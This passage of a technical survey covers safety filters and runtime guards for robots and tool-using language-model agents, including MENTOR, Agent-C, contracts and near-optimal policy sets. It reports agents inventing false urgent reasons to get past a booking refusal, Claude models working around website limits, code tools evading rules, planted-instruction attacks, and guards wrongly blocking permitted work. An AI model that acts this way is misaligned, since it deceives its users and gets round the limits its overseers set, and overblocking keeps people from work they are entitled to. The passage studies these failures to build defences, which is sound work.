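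In one of the paper's examples, a drone must avoid obstacles in the wind. The unconditional explanation shows that the wind in the model is strong enough to push the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then causes a collision. An engineer might decide that real wind doesn't reverse so abruptly and exclude such reversals from the model. The specification may then become realizable, but the resulting shield protects the drone only while the wind behaves as assumed.

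Conditional explanations are much harder to compute. With the faster of the two methods in the paper, an unconditional search over 100 steps took 8 to 14 seconds on industrial specifications, after a few seconds of preparation. A conditional search over ten steps took from about six minutes to an hour and a half, and a search over 20 steps gave no result for half of the 16 specifications. If the unconditional search finds nothing, the specification may still be unrealizable.

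### Sets described by a learned score

Some failures are easy to recognise but very hard to express as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They used a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the *latent*, and predicts how the latent changes after an action. A classifier $\ell$, trained on labelled images, gives a negative value if sweets have already spilled. A further network then learns an approximate solution of

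$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\Bigr\},$$

where $z$ is the latent and $f(z,a)$ the predicted latent after action $a$. If $V(z)$ is negative, either the failure has happened or no action can prevent it. The states with $V(z) \ge 0$ therefore correspond to the winning region, and the allowed set is

$$\{a : V(f(z,a)) > \varepsilon\},$$

with a small safety margin $\varepsilon$.

This definition covers every action the arm can perform, and testing an action takes a single prediction. If the action fails, the filter replaces it with the output of another network, trained to pick the safest action. Nakamura and colleagues name as a limitation that the filter doesn't look for the nearest allowed action.

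For a policy trained on risky demonstrations, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, and three of those four spilled a single sweet. It also worked with bags of a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of sweets in stiffer bags. *AnySafe* (2025) later extended the approach so that users can specify an outcome to avoid by providing an image at runtime, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applied a filter of this kind to a real humanoid robot.

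A learned filter can make two kinds of error. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of unsafe cases it lets through, and the *false-blocking rate* is the share of safe cases it refuses. Nakamura and colleagues measured both on a simulated car for which they could compute the correct answer. About 22% of all states were unsafe. The filter wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states, so its false-acceptance rate was 1.4%, and its false-blocking rate was 2.7%.

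Such figures hold for situations like those in the test, but a filter can fail in others. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model that had no training data from inside one of two forbidden regions. When it predicted a path into that region, the imagined car suddenly jumped to a safe place, so the filter could rate the path as safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. They set the limit on disagreement using only familiar data, since by definition they have no examples of unfamiliar situations. This limit controls how often the filter flags familiar situations, but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

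### Trading one error for the other

An engineer can lower the false-acceptance rate by making the threshold stricter, but this increases false blocking. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this increase in a simulation where a ball has to roll through a U-shaped maze. A block stands in a different place in each episode, and only the camera shows where. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

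The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold, which is set by *conformal calibration*. To limit the chance of accepting an unsafe action to 2%, the threshold was the 11th lowest score among 598 unsafe actions that the filter had not seen in training. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and being accepted. This holds even for a poor filter, but a poor filter usually refuses more safe actions.

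The table shows the percentage of safe actions that each of three filters refuses at different limits. The first filter uses the latent of an ordinary world model, the second uses the latent of a world model that also learned from safety labels, and the third uses the output of a separate network trained only on those labels.

| Limit on false acceptance | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
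| Ordinary world model | 66.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| World model with safety labels | 64.3 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 19.6 | 4.2 |
| Separate safety network | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |

The ordinary world model does badly because its latent representation contains little information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. Changing the filter's threshold cannot fix this, because the information is missing before the filter computes its score.

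The average false-acceptance rate also hides this weakness. The filter accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. With the separate safety network, the latter rate was 3%.

A filter that rejects too many actions can keep the system from doing its task. Without a filter, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes in which this was possible, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The filter with the separate network kept the success rate at 72% and reduced contacts to 7% of episodes. The filter based on the ordinary world model reduced contacts to 4%, but it also lowered the success rate to 39%.

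### How search magnifies error

To find an allowed action, software can generate candidates until one passes the test. With a formula this is harmless, because a candidate that violates the formula never passes, however many the software tries. With a learned score, each bad candidate has another chance of slipping through. If the false-acceptance rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ bad candidates passes is

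$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| False-acceptance rate | 1 bad candidate | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of accepting at least one of 200 bad candidates at 1%, the filter would need a false-acceptance rate of about 0.005%. Conformal calibration would require roughly 19,900 unsafe examples to reach that rate, over 30 times as many as Mootz and colleagues used for their threshold. The stricter limit would probably also block many more safe actions, since their filters already refused 28% to 67% of them at a limit of 0.2%.

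How much damage this does depends on what share of the candidates are good. A filter might accept 1% of bad candidates and refuse 16% of good ones. If half of 1,000 candidates are good, about 420 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so about 1% of the actions that pass are bad. If only one candidate in 1,000 is good, about ten bad ones pass and usually one good one, so more than 90% of the actions that pass are bad. The same filter can work well for a robot on an open floor and fail when nearly every possible action is wrong.

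The errors are rarely independent. If all the candidates are slight variations of one action, they may all pass or all fail, and 200 attempts then carry little more risk than one. But the filter that couldn't detect the block accepted the action in both scenes in 116 of the 600 pairs. In those scenes, a bad action passes on the first attempt and on every repeat. A search for high safety scores can do worse than the formula predicts, because it moves towards the filter's largest errors.

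Conformal calibration doesn't cover this case. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left planner-proposed actions for future work. In their experiment, the planner used the world model to compare 300 candidates at a time, but the filter checked only the plan it chose. The good results with the separate safety network therefore don't show how the filter would perform if the planner searched for plans the filter would accept.

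### Which operations survive

| Operation | Formula | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Test an action | exact, if the model is correct | possible, with errors |
| Find an allowed action | yes, if the specification is realizable and the solver is fast enough | only with a reliable backup action |
| Find the nearest one | yes, if the optimiser finishes in time | only by a search that magnifies errors |
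| Show the whole set | yes, but readable only in simple cases | no |

A backup action can make searching unnecessary. Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 simulations of the maze, and in all of them braking brought the ball to rest without any later contact. If braking works from the present state, it will also work from the next one, so the filter can always fall back on it. This requires a known manoeuvre like braking, and a language-model agent may have to learn how to recover. Braking is also seldom the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed.

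Displaying the allowed set is difficult even with an exact formula. The four-row table for $x$ and $y$ is easy to read, but the navigation robot's rules involve 23 distances and a record of past actions. At any given moment these are known and only the turn and the forward movement remain to be chosen, so a screen could display the allowed combinations as an area. A robot arm with seven joints has too many action dimensions to display this way.

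With a learned score, the software would have to test actions one by one. An action in the maze consists of ten numbers, so trying just ten values for each takes ten billion tests. The software could instead show a person a few actions that passed, but if good actions are rare, most of those shown may be bad.

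## Do allowed sets work for language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, each of which names a tool, such as one that books flights, and fills in arguments, such as the route and travel class. There are too many possible arguments to list, but an agent usually has only a few dozen tools, so an engineer can compute a permissive strategy over the tool names, as they would for a robot with only a few moves, and check the arguments with formulas.

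MENTOR, the shield that Anand and colleagues built, works this way. It uses strategy templates to keep agents within the rules of a company's written manual. In the main example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the manual has three rules:

1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Do not book a flight for a trip under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

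The distance is 700 km and the employee gives no urgent reason, so the agent should check the distance and then book an economy seat.

### From the manual to a game

Three language-model agents write the formal rules, once for each manual. A translator turns the manual into formulas. An evaluator writes sample runs and uses the manual to judge whether each one complies. An ordinary program applies the formulas to these runs and reports every disagreement with the evaluator's judgements to the translator, which can revise the formula or contest the judgement. An orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements.

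The formulas below express the first two rules and the request. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and W means that the left side holds until the right side happens, or forever if the right side never does.

- $\neg(\text{train} \lor \text{flight})\ \mathrm{W}\ \text{check}$: the agent books nothing before it has checked the distance.
- $\Box(\text{short} \to \Box\,\neg\text{flight})$: once a check returns less than 500 km, the agent never books a flight.
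- $\Diamond(\text{train confirmed} \lor \text{flight confirmed})$: a booking eventually succeeds.

MENTOR tracks these conditions separately for each route. Otherwise, checking the distance to Chicago would also permit a booking to Montreal, and one short trip would rule out flights on every route.

MENTOR then builds a game graph in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. Each state stores only what the formulas still require. In each state, the strategy template marks a tool as *unsafe* if calling it would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and as *progressing* if calling it would help complete the task.

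| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| distance not yet checked | book a train, book a flight, finish | check the distance |
| under 500 km | book a flight, finish | book a train |
| 500 km or more | finish | book a train, book a flight |
| booking confirmed | book a flight, if under 500 km | finish |

The agent may call any tool that is not unsafe, even one that makes no progress. For example, it can check the distance a second time before booking.

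Getting the trip booked is a liveness objective, but MENTOR can enforce part of it as a safety rule because an agent ends its run with a closing call. MENTOR blocks that call until a booking succeeds. An agent could still obey the rule without ever booking, by checking distances forever. In the main experiments, a run stops after 40 calls, and the shield lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if a requirement is still unmet.

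The guarantee is also weaker than in the five-state game. An airline can refuse every booking, so no strategy can guarantee the traveller a seat. Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if the agent could still finish compliantly after it. By that definition, it would be safe for the robot to enter the crossing at E, since it may come back unharmed. Suppose a manual required every hotel booking to come with a flight. Booking the hotel first would count as safe as long as some flight might be available, but the agent could end up with a hotel and no flight.

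### Checking arguments and labelling text

After the distance check, the template marks booking a flight as progressing whatever the travel class, because it considers only the names of the tools. A separate formula covers the third rule:

$$\text{class} = \text{business} \;\to\; \text{allowed}(h, x, y).$$

Here $\text{allowed}(h, x, y)$ is true only if the history $h$ shows that there is an urgent reason and that no economy seat is available on the route from $x$ to $y$. The history is already fixed when the agent proposes a call, so this condition is either true or false, and the solver searches only over the arguments. If the condition is false and the agent proposes business class, MENTOR blocks the call. The solver then looks for arguments that keep the route and satisfy the formula, and returns the same flight in economy.

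A solver can't process the employee's request or a tool result written as a sentence, so MENTOR uses another language model, the *labeler*, to convert them. Before the first call, the labeler turns the request into a record: from Toronto, to Chicago, business class, not urgent. When the distance tool returns prose, the labeler picks one entry or none from a short list, with entries such as "at least 500 km".

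Every step after labelling is deterministic, so a wrong label always leads to a wrong decision. In one test, an agent based on the open model Qwen3 worked on a set of tasks called Sneaky Sasquatch, some of which involve treating patients. The agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, on 68% with a small open model trained for labelling, and on between 2% and 7% with five open models that had no such training. Without any shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs, a stricter measure, on 33% of the tasks, so a poor labeler was much worse than no shield. On a set of retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

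### Delivering the decision

MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text or by changing how the model writes. The *prompt shield* stops a disallowed call from running and sends the agent the rule it would have broken, along with a specific call to make next. For example, if the agent tries to book a train first, it receives the first rule and the complete distance call for Toronto and Chicago. After an allowed call, the shield reminds the agent what it still has to do. The shield works with any model, including commercial ones, but a weak model may ignore the advice.

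The *token shield* adapts the method of STARs to the tokens of a tool call. It gives probability zero to any token that can only lead to an unsafe tool name. The names of the flight and train tools may begin with the same tokens, so the shield can mask those only when both tools are unsafe. It also raises the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau,$$

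where $p(\tau)$ is the model's own probability for token $\tau$, and $\eta$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows with every step in which the agent doesn't make the call. Suppose the model gives such a token a probability of 1%, the shield changes no other token, and the counter grows by one each time. The probability rises to 34% at the first step, 51% at the second and 60% at the third.

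The shield restricts each argument separately, so the completed call can still contain a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore also checks the whole call before it runs.

### How much MENTOR helped

The main benchmark, MANTRA, has 191 tasks in four domains, two of them adapted from an existing benchmark for retail and airline agents. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. This measure suits a company that wants its manual followed every time, but it is demanding. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success in each run would succeed in all five only about 33% of the time.

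The table gives percentages without and with the prompt shield for two commercial models. The last two columns use more lenient measures from the paper's appendix.

| Agent and domain | All five runs | Average run | At least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, Operations | 62 → 77 | 72 → 82 | 81 → 85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 → 63 | 71 → 77 | 95 → 86 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 21 → 40 | 39 → 53 | 61 → 63 |
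| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34 → 61 | 47 → 65 | 73 → 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Operations | 64 → 72 | 76 → 78 | 89 → 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sneaky Sasquatch | 58 → 72 | 71 → 80 | 88 → 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23 → 26 | 29 → 41 | 42 → 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 55 → 64 | 67 → 67 | 75 → 70 |

The first column improves in all eight rows, but some gains are small. Its standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so Haiku's gain from 23% to 26% on retail tasks could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 mini gained most on the airline tasks but still failed at least once on 39% of them.

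The shield mostly made the agents more consistent. On the airline tasks, Haiku succeeded in 67% of single runs with or without the shield, but with it the successes were concentrated on fewer tasks. In five of the eight rows, the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once fell. A rule or label may block the right call in every run of the same task. With the prompt shield, five of the six agents tested, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Haiku 4.5, completed 86% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks at least once. Such different models probably wouldn't agree so closely if their own abilities set the limit. But the rules alone can't explain the limit, since two of the models reached 91% with the token shield.

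Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three other guards on four open models. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call. Progent uses a language model to write restrictions during the run and a program to enforce them. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, which MENTOR's translation process generated for this comparison. Without a guard, Gemma 4, a small open model, succeeded in all five runs on 51% of the Operations tasks. That share was 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR's prompt shield. Gemma 4 with the shield did better on these tasks than either commercial model without one.

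The gains for open models are less certain than for commercial ones because the paper reports inconsistent unshielded results. For Qwen3 on the Operations tasks, the main table lists 45% and an appendix table lists 28%. With the strongest open model, Qwen3.6, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR in average runs on two of the four domains, so a capable agent may need less guidance.

### Why blocking alone leaves agents stuck

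The paper traces many of the other guards' failures to agents that kept repeating blocked calls. In a test version of the travel task, a user asked for business class on a short flight without an urgent reason. AgentSpec correctly blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest booking economy instead. In five of those runs, the agent never booked a flight.

A blocked call leaves the game in the same state, so repeating the call gets the same refusal. The agent's input still contains the request for business class, with only a refusal added, so the most likely call may well be the same as before. A robot's post-shield avoids this problem by replacing the action, which moves the robot to a new state. A guard that only refuses leaves the agent to find an allowed call among a very large number of possible ones.

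DynaGuard made the problem worse because its judge received a record of the calls that had run but not of the ones it had blocked. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it had misread the manual as requiring the user's confirmation before any action. The agent cycled through the same three calls until the run ended. In another task, it prevented the agent from finishing because a report supposedly still had to be archived, although the agent had already archived it.

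MENTOR's suggestions prevent this only if the agent follows them. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, the agent must check the food inventory before feeding a patient. With the prompt shield, Llama 3.1 ignored the suggestion to check, repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it couldn't write the blocked call, so it checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. Across the four MANTRA domains, the token shield raised the rate at which Llama succeeded in all five runs from roughly 5–20% to roughly 30–60%. Stronger models usually did better with the prompt shield.

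### Other ways to check tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call while the model is writing it. A solver tests whether adding the proposed call to the history would break a rule. If it would, the model backs up and writes another. Commercial models don't expose all their token probabilities, so with them Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

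Agent-C can also query the data behind the tools. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Store policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions included this policy. When Agent-C was added, it compared the account with the order's record, and the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a human.

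With Agent-C, compliance with the tool rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% compliance is partly a result of the design, because Agent-C runs a call only if the solver accepts it. If the model produces no acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C records an error. It can also detect at the end of a run that a required call may be missing, but it cannot force the agent to make that call.

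Contracts take a similar approach without a solver at runtime. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes each requirement as an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. Finite automata track the order of tool calls, their arguments and running totals. For example, a contract can require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42, so the system blocks a $50 refund even after approval.

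Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks from seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Anand and colleagues call their benchmark AgentOrca. MENTOR's prompt shield raised Llama 3.1's score on its banking tasks from 0% to 76%.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no rules given | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
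| second model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| contracts | 90% | 98% |

Giving the agent the rules as text made it refuse many permitted tasks, and the second model refused most of them. The contracts barely reduced the number of permitted tasks completed. With a weaker model, the contracts blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while rules in the instructions blocked only 45%. But the weaker model completed just 68% of the permitted tasks under the contracts, so the allowed set did not make up for its lack of skill. In the healthcare domain, the stronger agent sometimes gave up after a block although it was free to try again.

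Both Agent-C and the contracts had detailed rules for each application. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five general rules work. Each rule requires earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting something or transferring money. The paper applied the rules to recorded runs and did not run an agent.

The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in which individually harmless calls add up to harm. They also flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads. But they flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs, which is too many for automatic blocking. This was largely because the recordings almost never contain approvals and have no timestamps, so a rule such as "no transfer without approval" flags nearly every transfer. In AgentDojo, the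 user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later.

More specific rules did better. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, false alarms in banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. An allowed set that depends on history therefore needs a record that contains the relevant history. Outsiders must also be unable to write to that record, or they may be able to defeat the check.

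### One tool name, many effects

The AgentDojo recordings contain only 68 different tools, and those from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contain only 26. A game over lists this short is easy to solve. But the rules in a manual concern what a call does, and a tool's name may reveal little about that.

Kekatos and colleagues had to sort tools into types of risky action by keywords in their names. On 54 names that they also sorted by hand, the keywords gave the correct type for 47. At first, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. The rules flagged 26% to 44% of ordinary AgentDojo runs, depending on which of four ways of sorting the tools was used.

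Tool-call arguments narrow the gap only if they are checked. On another benchmark, agents had to look up a patient's insurance status and then register the patient with the result, but the scoring program ignored the registration entries. Anand and colleagues found that the entries didn't match the lookups in 68% of the runs scored as successes for an unshielded Qwen3. MENTOR has a rule that compares the two, and none of the successful runs with its prompt shield had this error.

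No such comparison is available for a tool that runs arbitrary code. Suppose the travel agent can also run any program it writes. One program might convert a price into Canadian dollars, and another might buy a ticket on an airline's website. Both count as the same move in the game. The first rule forbids calls to the booking tools before a distance check, so it doesn't cover a purchase made by a program. MENTOR would also have no confirmed booking on record, so the shield would stop the agent from finishing and recommend making a booking. The traveller could end up with two tickets.

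If the engineer marks the code tool as unsafe, the agent can't use it to buy a ticket, but it can't use it to convert currency either. If the engineer allows the tool, the booking rules no longer guarantee anything about bookings, because the agent could buy a ticket by running a program. A formula over the program's text can't in general separate the harmless programs from the others, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would buy a ticket.

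The engineer could use a learned classifier to check each program, but the classifier would make errors, and an agent that rewrites a rejected program until one passes would give it many chances to make one. Agents do sometimes look for ways around obstacles. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use.

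The gap is smaller if the agent has only narrow tools, or if the check can inspect what a call would change. Agent-C's query about the payment method is an example of such a check. But an engineer has to write a query for every effect that matters, and a general-purpose code tool is useful because nobody has to list its effects in advance.

### False reasons and unchecked replies

Even a narrow tool can take an argument that needs to be true. When agents without a shield tried to book business class on the short flight, the booking tool rejected the call and returned a message that business class required an urgent business need. The agents often made up such a need and tried again. A solver can check that the stated reason isn't blank, but not that it is true.

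Progent's rules checked only that the travel class was valid, so they accepted both the business-class request and the false reason. DynaGuard's judge rejected the false reason in ten runs and accepted it in two. MENTOR suggested that the agent book economy before the booking tool could return a message about an urgent need. In the one run where the agent made up a reason anyway, MENTOR blocked the call because its rule accepts only reasons given in the user's original request.

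This works because the labeler records the request before the agent's first call, and nothing the agent writes later can change that record. The method would fail if a legitimate reason could come up later, for instance if the traveller mentioned a medical emergency halfway through the conversation. MENTOR would then have to reject a true reason or accept new information from a conversation that the agent also writes to.

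MENTOR doesn't check the agent's replies, so an agent could book the economy seat correctly and then tell the traveller that the ticket is for business class. Anand and colleagues therefore consider MENTOR unsuitable for tasks that require a conversation with a person.

The contracts are similarly limited because they can match patterns in an agent's text but can't judge its meaning. Xiao and colleagues examined the planted-instruction attacks that their contracts missed in recorded AgentDojo runs. In 82% of these attacks, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through what the agent wrote in its reply.

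## What is guaranteed when the model and the objective are only approximate?

MENTOR can enforce every rule in the travel manual while the agent tells the traveller something false, because no rule covers the agent's replies. A correct proof may guarantee less than people expect when the objective leaves something out, as it does here, when the model's probabilities are wrong, or when designers deliberately accept actions that are only close to the best. Researchers can compute a limit on the loss from near-optimal actions and uncertain probabilities, but not from an incomplete objective, because the missing part isn't in the mathematics.

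### Small losses add up

In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) wanted decision support systems to suggest several treatments to a doctor instead of prescribing one. The differences between the best few treatments are often medically unimportant, and the doctor may know something about the patient that the model leaves out. Their set-valued policies keep the result close to the optimum whichever suggested treatment the doctor picks.

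Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected total if the system takes action $a$ now and the best actions afterwards. A reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The obvious near-optimal set contains every action within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\Pi(s) = \{a : Q^*(s,a) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon\}.$$

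Each action in this set costs at most $\varepsilon$ if all later choices are optimal. But a doctor who may choose freely today may also choose freely at the next visit. Write $W(s)$ for the expected total when every choice is the worst one the set allows. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prove a limit on the total loss:

1. Let $\bar a$ be the worst allowed choice at $s$, and $s'$ the next state. Then $V^*(s) - W(s) = [V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\bar a)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') - W(s')]$.
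2. The first bracket is at most $\varepsilon$, because $\bar a$ belongs to the set.
3. If $D$ is the largest loss from any state, then $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, so $D \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $0.01/0.01 = 1.0$, a hundred times the margin for a single action.

A loss of 1.0 matters more when the total available reward is small. For a robot that can earn 1 at every step and collect up to 100 in total, it is a loss of 1%. But suppose the only reward is 1 for delivering a parcel, and the robot can either deliver it now or wait. Waiting one step reduces the reward's value to 0.99. The loss is 0.01, so waiting is in the allowed set, and it remains there at every later step. A robot that always waits never delivers the parcel and loses the full 1.0.

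A designer who wants to limit the total loss to $\Delta$ can set $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\Delta$. For a total loss of 0.01, each action must be within 0.0001 of the best. This limit excludes waiting in the parcel example, but it also excludes actions that would be harmless if the robot took them only once.

Tang and colleagues therefore judge each action by the worst future that the set itself allows. They also replace the fixed margin with a percentage $\zeta$ of the optimal value, since the same absolute loss can be much more serious for a very sick patient than for a healthier one. With $Q^\Pi$ for the value of an action followed by the worst allowed choices, their rule is

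$$\Pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\Pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)\}.$$

The set appears on both sides of this definition, and sometimes no set satisfies it. In one of the paper's examples, a robot stands next to a goal worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 0.2$. If it steps away and comes straight back, the goal is still worth 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the set should include stepping away. But if it does, the robot can keep stepping away and never reach the goal, so the action no longer qualifies. Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one set satisfies the definition if no state can recur and no reward is negative, as in a treatment plan with a fixed number of stages and rewards only for good outcomes.

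They also applied the method to hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. With a margin of 5%, half of the health states had more than one acceptable combination of drug and fluid doses. Patients in better health had more alternatives on average, probably because the choice of treatment affected their survival less.

### When the probabilities are estimates

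An action that is close to the best in an estimated model may be far from the best in reality. One remedy is an *interval MDP*, which replaces each transition probability with a range. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2026) extends the permissive synthesis of Dräger and colleagues to such models. Its algorithm tries to allow as many actions in total as possible while ensuring that every way of choosing among them meets the requirement for all probabilities in the ranges.

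In their main example, a robot can drive fast and reach its goal directly with an estimated probability of 0.78. Driving at medium speed is safer but takes two moves.

| Uncertainty in each probability | Required chance of reaching the goal | Allowed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 65% | fast |
| ±0.10 | 60% | fast, medium |
| ±0.05 | 65% | fast, medium |

In the worst case in the first row, the fast route still succeeds with probability 0.68. The medium route fails the test because the uncertainty affects both of its moves. If each move had an estimated success probability of 0.9, the estimate for the whole route would be 0.81, higher than the estimate for the fast route. But the worst case would be $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, just below the requirement. More data could therefore make the medium route available again even if the estimate didn't change.

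On three of four benchmarks, Huynh and colleagues kept more than 96% of the available actions, and on the fourth they kept 67% to 74%. A single policy keeps between 24% and 50%. However, these percentages count every action equally, so a high one doesn't mean alternatives remain where a robot is most likely to need them. Computing time depended more on the structure of the problem than on its size. A navigation model with 567 states took 43 minutes with the faster of the two methods, while an obstacle course with about 113,000 states took three seconds.

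Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the probability ranges from repeated trials for their robust shield, which divides a risk allowance among the possible next states. They use a standard confidence interval for each transition, made wide enough that, with high confidence, every interval contains its true probability.

This takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers observe 1,000 trips across E without a collision. On its own, the 95% interval for the collision probability runs from 0 to 0.37%. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and all their intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence, this one extends to 1.05%. The engineers then couldn't show that even one crossing meets the owner's 1% limit.

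No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least a certain minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough trials make it very unlikely that the engineers have overlooked one.

In their experiments, shields built as if the estimates were exact often missed the required safety level when data were scarce, although the shielded policies earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement, but with very few samples the researchers sometimes couldn't build one, because the intervals were so wide that no policy was safe for every value in them. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to measure rare failures, so the evidence for the safety guarantee comes mainly from the theorem. The theorem requires that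 the system behaves in use as it did during the trials. For example, intervals estimated on a dry corridor floor are not guaranteed to hold when the floor is wet.

### Comparing each plan with the best one for the same model

A fixed requirement such as "a success rate of at least 65%" has to be low enough for the least favourable model. In a favourable model where 95% is possible, it would permit a large loss. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, instead limit the loss relative to the best result possible in each model:

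$$\mathcal{L}_s(\Pi) = \max_{M}\,\{V^*_M(s) - W^\Pi_M(s)\}.$$

Both values inside the brackets refer to the same model $M$. Subtracting the lowest value of $W$ in any model from the highest value of $V^*$ in any model would be simpler, but it can greatly overstate the loss. If a state offers only one action, choosing it loses nothing, yet the two extremes may still differ widely. In one of the paper's examples, this kind of calculation gives a limit of about 0.21 when the true loss is 0.01.

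The exact loss is hard to compute. Song and Marrero prove that finding a model that violates the limit is NP-hard, even when the policy offers only one action in each state. Checking only the most extreme probabilities can underestimate the loss. In a three-state example, the largest loss at the extremes is 1.43, but a model between them gives 1.63. Song and Marrero therefore compute upper bounds on the loss and add actions one at a time while the bound stays within the limit. This set is always safe under the models considered, though it may leave out some acceptable actions.

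Uncertainty can also leave no acceptable set. In tests where every reward and probability varied independently, the method found no guaranteed policy for any uncertain model with eight or more states. In many of these cases, provably no such policy existed. But in many real problems, a few unknown quantities affect all the probabilities together, which rules out most of the combinations that independent variation allows.

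### Choosing treatments for high blood pressure

Song and Marrero applied this to treatment for high blood pressure, using a model with ten yearly decisions and up to 196 combinations of drug types. They modelled 4,590 people from a US health survey, who represent 66.5 million adults aged 40 to 60 with no previous heart attack or stroke. For 34.5 million of these adults, the study's medical rules allow only "no treatment" in every year. The other 32.0 million have several possible treatments in at least one year.

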